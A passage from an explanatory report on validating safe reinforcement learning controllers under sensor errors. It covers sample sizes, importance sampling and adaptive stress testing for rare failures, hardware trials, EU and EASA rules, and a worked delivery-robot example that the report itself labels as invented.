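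Mean cost needs a different sample-size calculation. If the measured mean is 4, the limit is 5 and the standard deviation between episodes is 9, the tester needs about 220 episodes to be 95% confident that the true mean is below the limit. A few extreme episodes can make the standard deviation unreliable, which is another reason to look at the worst tenth.

A developer who will deploy one particular policy needs many episodes with that policy, while testing whether an algorithm reliably produces safe policies requires many independent training runs. If five independently trained policies all pass, up to 45% of future training runs could still produce a policy that fails, by the same formula. Running a thousand more episodes with each of the five would not reduce that figure.

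### Finding rare failures

Random tests reveal fewer failures as a policy improves. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "curse of rarity". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for a more targeted search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

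Importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues used on their humanoid, can estimate how often rare failures occur. Suppose a robot fails when a Gaussian error exceeds 4σ, which happens about three times in 100,000. A tester can draw errors from a distribution centred on 4σ instead of zero, so that half the runs fail. Each failure is then weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the real probability density of the error *x* and *q* is the density used in the test. For an error of exactly 4σ, this weight is about 1/3,000. A thousand runs estimate the failure rate to within about 7%, while ordinary random testing would need about 7 million runs for the same precision.

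Real failures usually depend on a sequence of errors, which makes *q* much harder to choose. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a neural network to choose *q* from the system's current state. One of their tests used a simulated F-16 with a system designed to keep it from hitting the ground. The aircraft starts at 578 feet, rolled to one side with its nose 27 degrees down. The controller has to level the wings and then pull up, while random errors affect its readings of orientation and rotation rate for 200 steps.

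The estimated probability of a crash, from ten million ordinary simulations, was 6.59 in 100,000. With only 50,000 simulations, a tester would expect about three crashes, too few for a good estimate. Over ten trials of that size, random sampling's estimates were off by 74% on average. Delecki and colleagues' method was off by 9% with the same number of simulations. The network had learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

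This experiment is close to the test a safe RL policy needs, because it disturbs observations and counts physical failures. But its controller wasn't a safe RL policy, and the result depends on the assumed error distribution.

Importance sampling can also give consistent but wrong estimates. In another of the paper's tests, a pendulum could fall to the left or the right, but a competing method sampled falls in only one direction. Its estimates were consistently about half the true probability, so repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that some of these methods can dangerously underestimate a failure probability without any sign of trouble. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the work, and using the estimate from the ordinary tests if they produce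 several failures.

Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures by training a second reinforcement learning agent to choose the sensor errors. It does not estimate the probability of those failures. In Warner and colleagues' truck experiment, the second agent's reward at each step was the logarithm of the error's probability, so less probable errors earned less. If a run ended without a collision, the agent received a penalty that grew with the closest distance between the vehicles. The agent therefore learned to cause collisions while avoiding very improbable errors where it could.

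The developer still has to examine what the search finds. In four of the nine more plausible collisions in the truck experiment, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five were avoidable, so they were failures of the planning software. Another ten runs came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and these near misses give the developer more examples of the conditions that lead to failure.

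Targeted searches can also help a developer choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid controller from different stages of training. In the full set of random tests, 36 versions never failed, so those tests couldn't rank them. The version chosen by targeted search was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### What hardware trials add

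A simulator contains only the errors and physics programmed into it, so it may leave out wheel slip, changing light, vibration that disturbs a sensor, or delays between computers. Warner and colleagues didn't study the gap between their simulator and a real truck, so the collisions in their simulations indicate possible weaknesses that still need checking on the road or a test track.

The robot trial by Fan, Jiang and colleagues shows how to run such a check. The robot handled its own sensing while a separate workstation ran the policy, so the trial included the real communication between them. A run ended when an operator saw the robot leave the track. The researchers finished every session with an undisturbed run, which helps separate the effect of the disturbance from that of a weak battery or a change in lighting. Alternating disturbed and undisturbed runs would have been better, because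 conditions can drift during a session.

The trial also shows why the safety limit should be fixed in advance. Training allowed the policy to exceed the speed limit on 5% of steps, and without disturbance it did so on 4.2%. For scoring, the researchers added a turning-rate limit, set so that the undisturbed policy would exceed it about 5% of the time. The combined violation rate was 9.0%. The turning limit works for comparing disturbances, but it doesn't show whether the robot turned safely, since it was based on the robot's own behaviour.

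None of the 20 undisturbed runs left the track, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 14%. Hardware trials of this size can't show that failures are rare, but a developer can use them to check whether the simulator predicts the machine's behaviour at a few disturbance levels. If it does, the developer can rely on the simulator with more confidence for the thousands of runs that hardware can't provide. The trial also needs an independent measurement of the true state.

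### What current rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Where relevant, developers must also protect them against inputs designed to cause mistakes. A disturbance test could provide evidence that a system meets these requirements, but the article doesn't specify a noise level, number of episodes or acceptable failure rate.

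These requirements do not yet apply. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The deadline for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules is in August 2028. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendment as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions.

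The Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law. In the second edition of its machine learning guidance, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to check that a trained model remains stable when its inputs vary slightly and works in adverse conditions. That edition covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. A developer of a safe RL controller for an aircraft can follow the guidance's general approach, but it includes no ready-made disturbance test.

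### An invented worked example

In this invented example, a delivery robot has a speed limit of 2.0 metres per second and may exceed it on an average of up to 25 steps per 1,000-step episode. Its policy aims for a measured speed of 1.90 metres per second. With perfect sensors, the true speed varies around that target with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the robot exceeds the limit on 0.62% of steps, or about 6 per episode, and passes the nominal test.

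The developer then compares the speed sensor with a motion-capture system over 40 start-ups. The sensor's error hardly changes during a run but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the sensor reads 0.06 too low, the robot drives 0.06 faster than intended for the whole run.

A standard test with Gaussian noise misses the problem. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06 but changes at every step, the robot's inertia smooths out most of it. Suppose the noise varies the true speed by only 0.01. The average cost then rises to about 8, and the policy passes again.

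The developer next tests lasting errors at several multiples *k* of the measured size. Over all runs, the true speed has a standard deviation of √(0.04² + (0.06*k*)²), which gives these average costs:

| Error as a multiple of the real level | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 48 |
| 1 | 83 |
| 2 | 215 |

The policy first exceeds its limit at about 0.53 times the sensor's real error. At the real error, about 36% of runs have a cost above 25, and the worst 10% of runs have an average cost above 500.

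The developer can make the robot slower, improve the sensor or do both. Suppose that measuring the offset while the robot stands still, then subtracting it, reduces the lasting error from 0.06 to 0.02. The results at the real error level would be:

| Change | Target speed (m/s) | Average cost | Worst-tenth cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.90 | 83 | About 530 |
| Drive slower | 1.85 | 19 | About 170 |
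| Drive slower still | 1.79 | 2 | Under 20 |
| Correct the offset | 1.90 | 13 | About 55 |
| Correct the offset and drive slower | 1.85 | Under 1 | Under 5 |

The worst-tenth figures assume that nearly all the variation between runs comes from the sensor. Reducing the target speed to 1.85 meets the average limit and lowers speed by less than 3%, but some runs still have long violations. Adding the offset correction nearly eliminates them. The correction won't work if the error comes from worn wheels, because that error grows with speed and disappears when the robot is parked.

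The developer could also retrain the policy with lasting errors in the simulator, or add a safety filter with a margin for these errors, and then repeat the whole test. The unchanged robot would pass if the cost limit were raised to 100, but the developer would need evidence that 100 steps of speeding per run are harmless.
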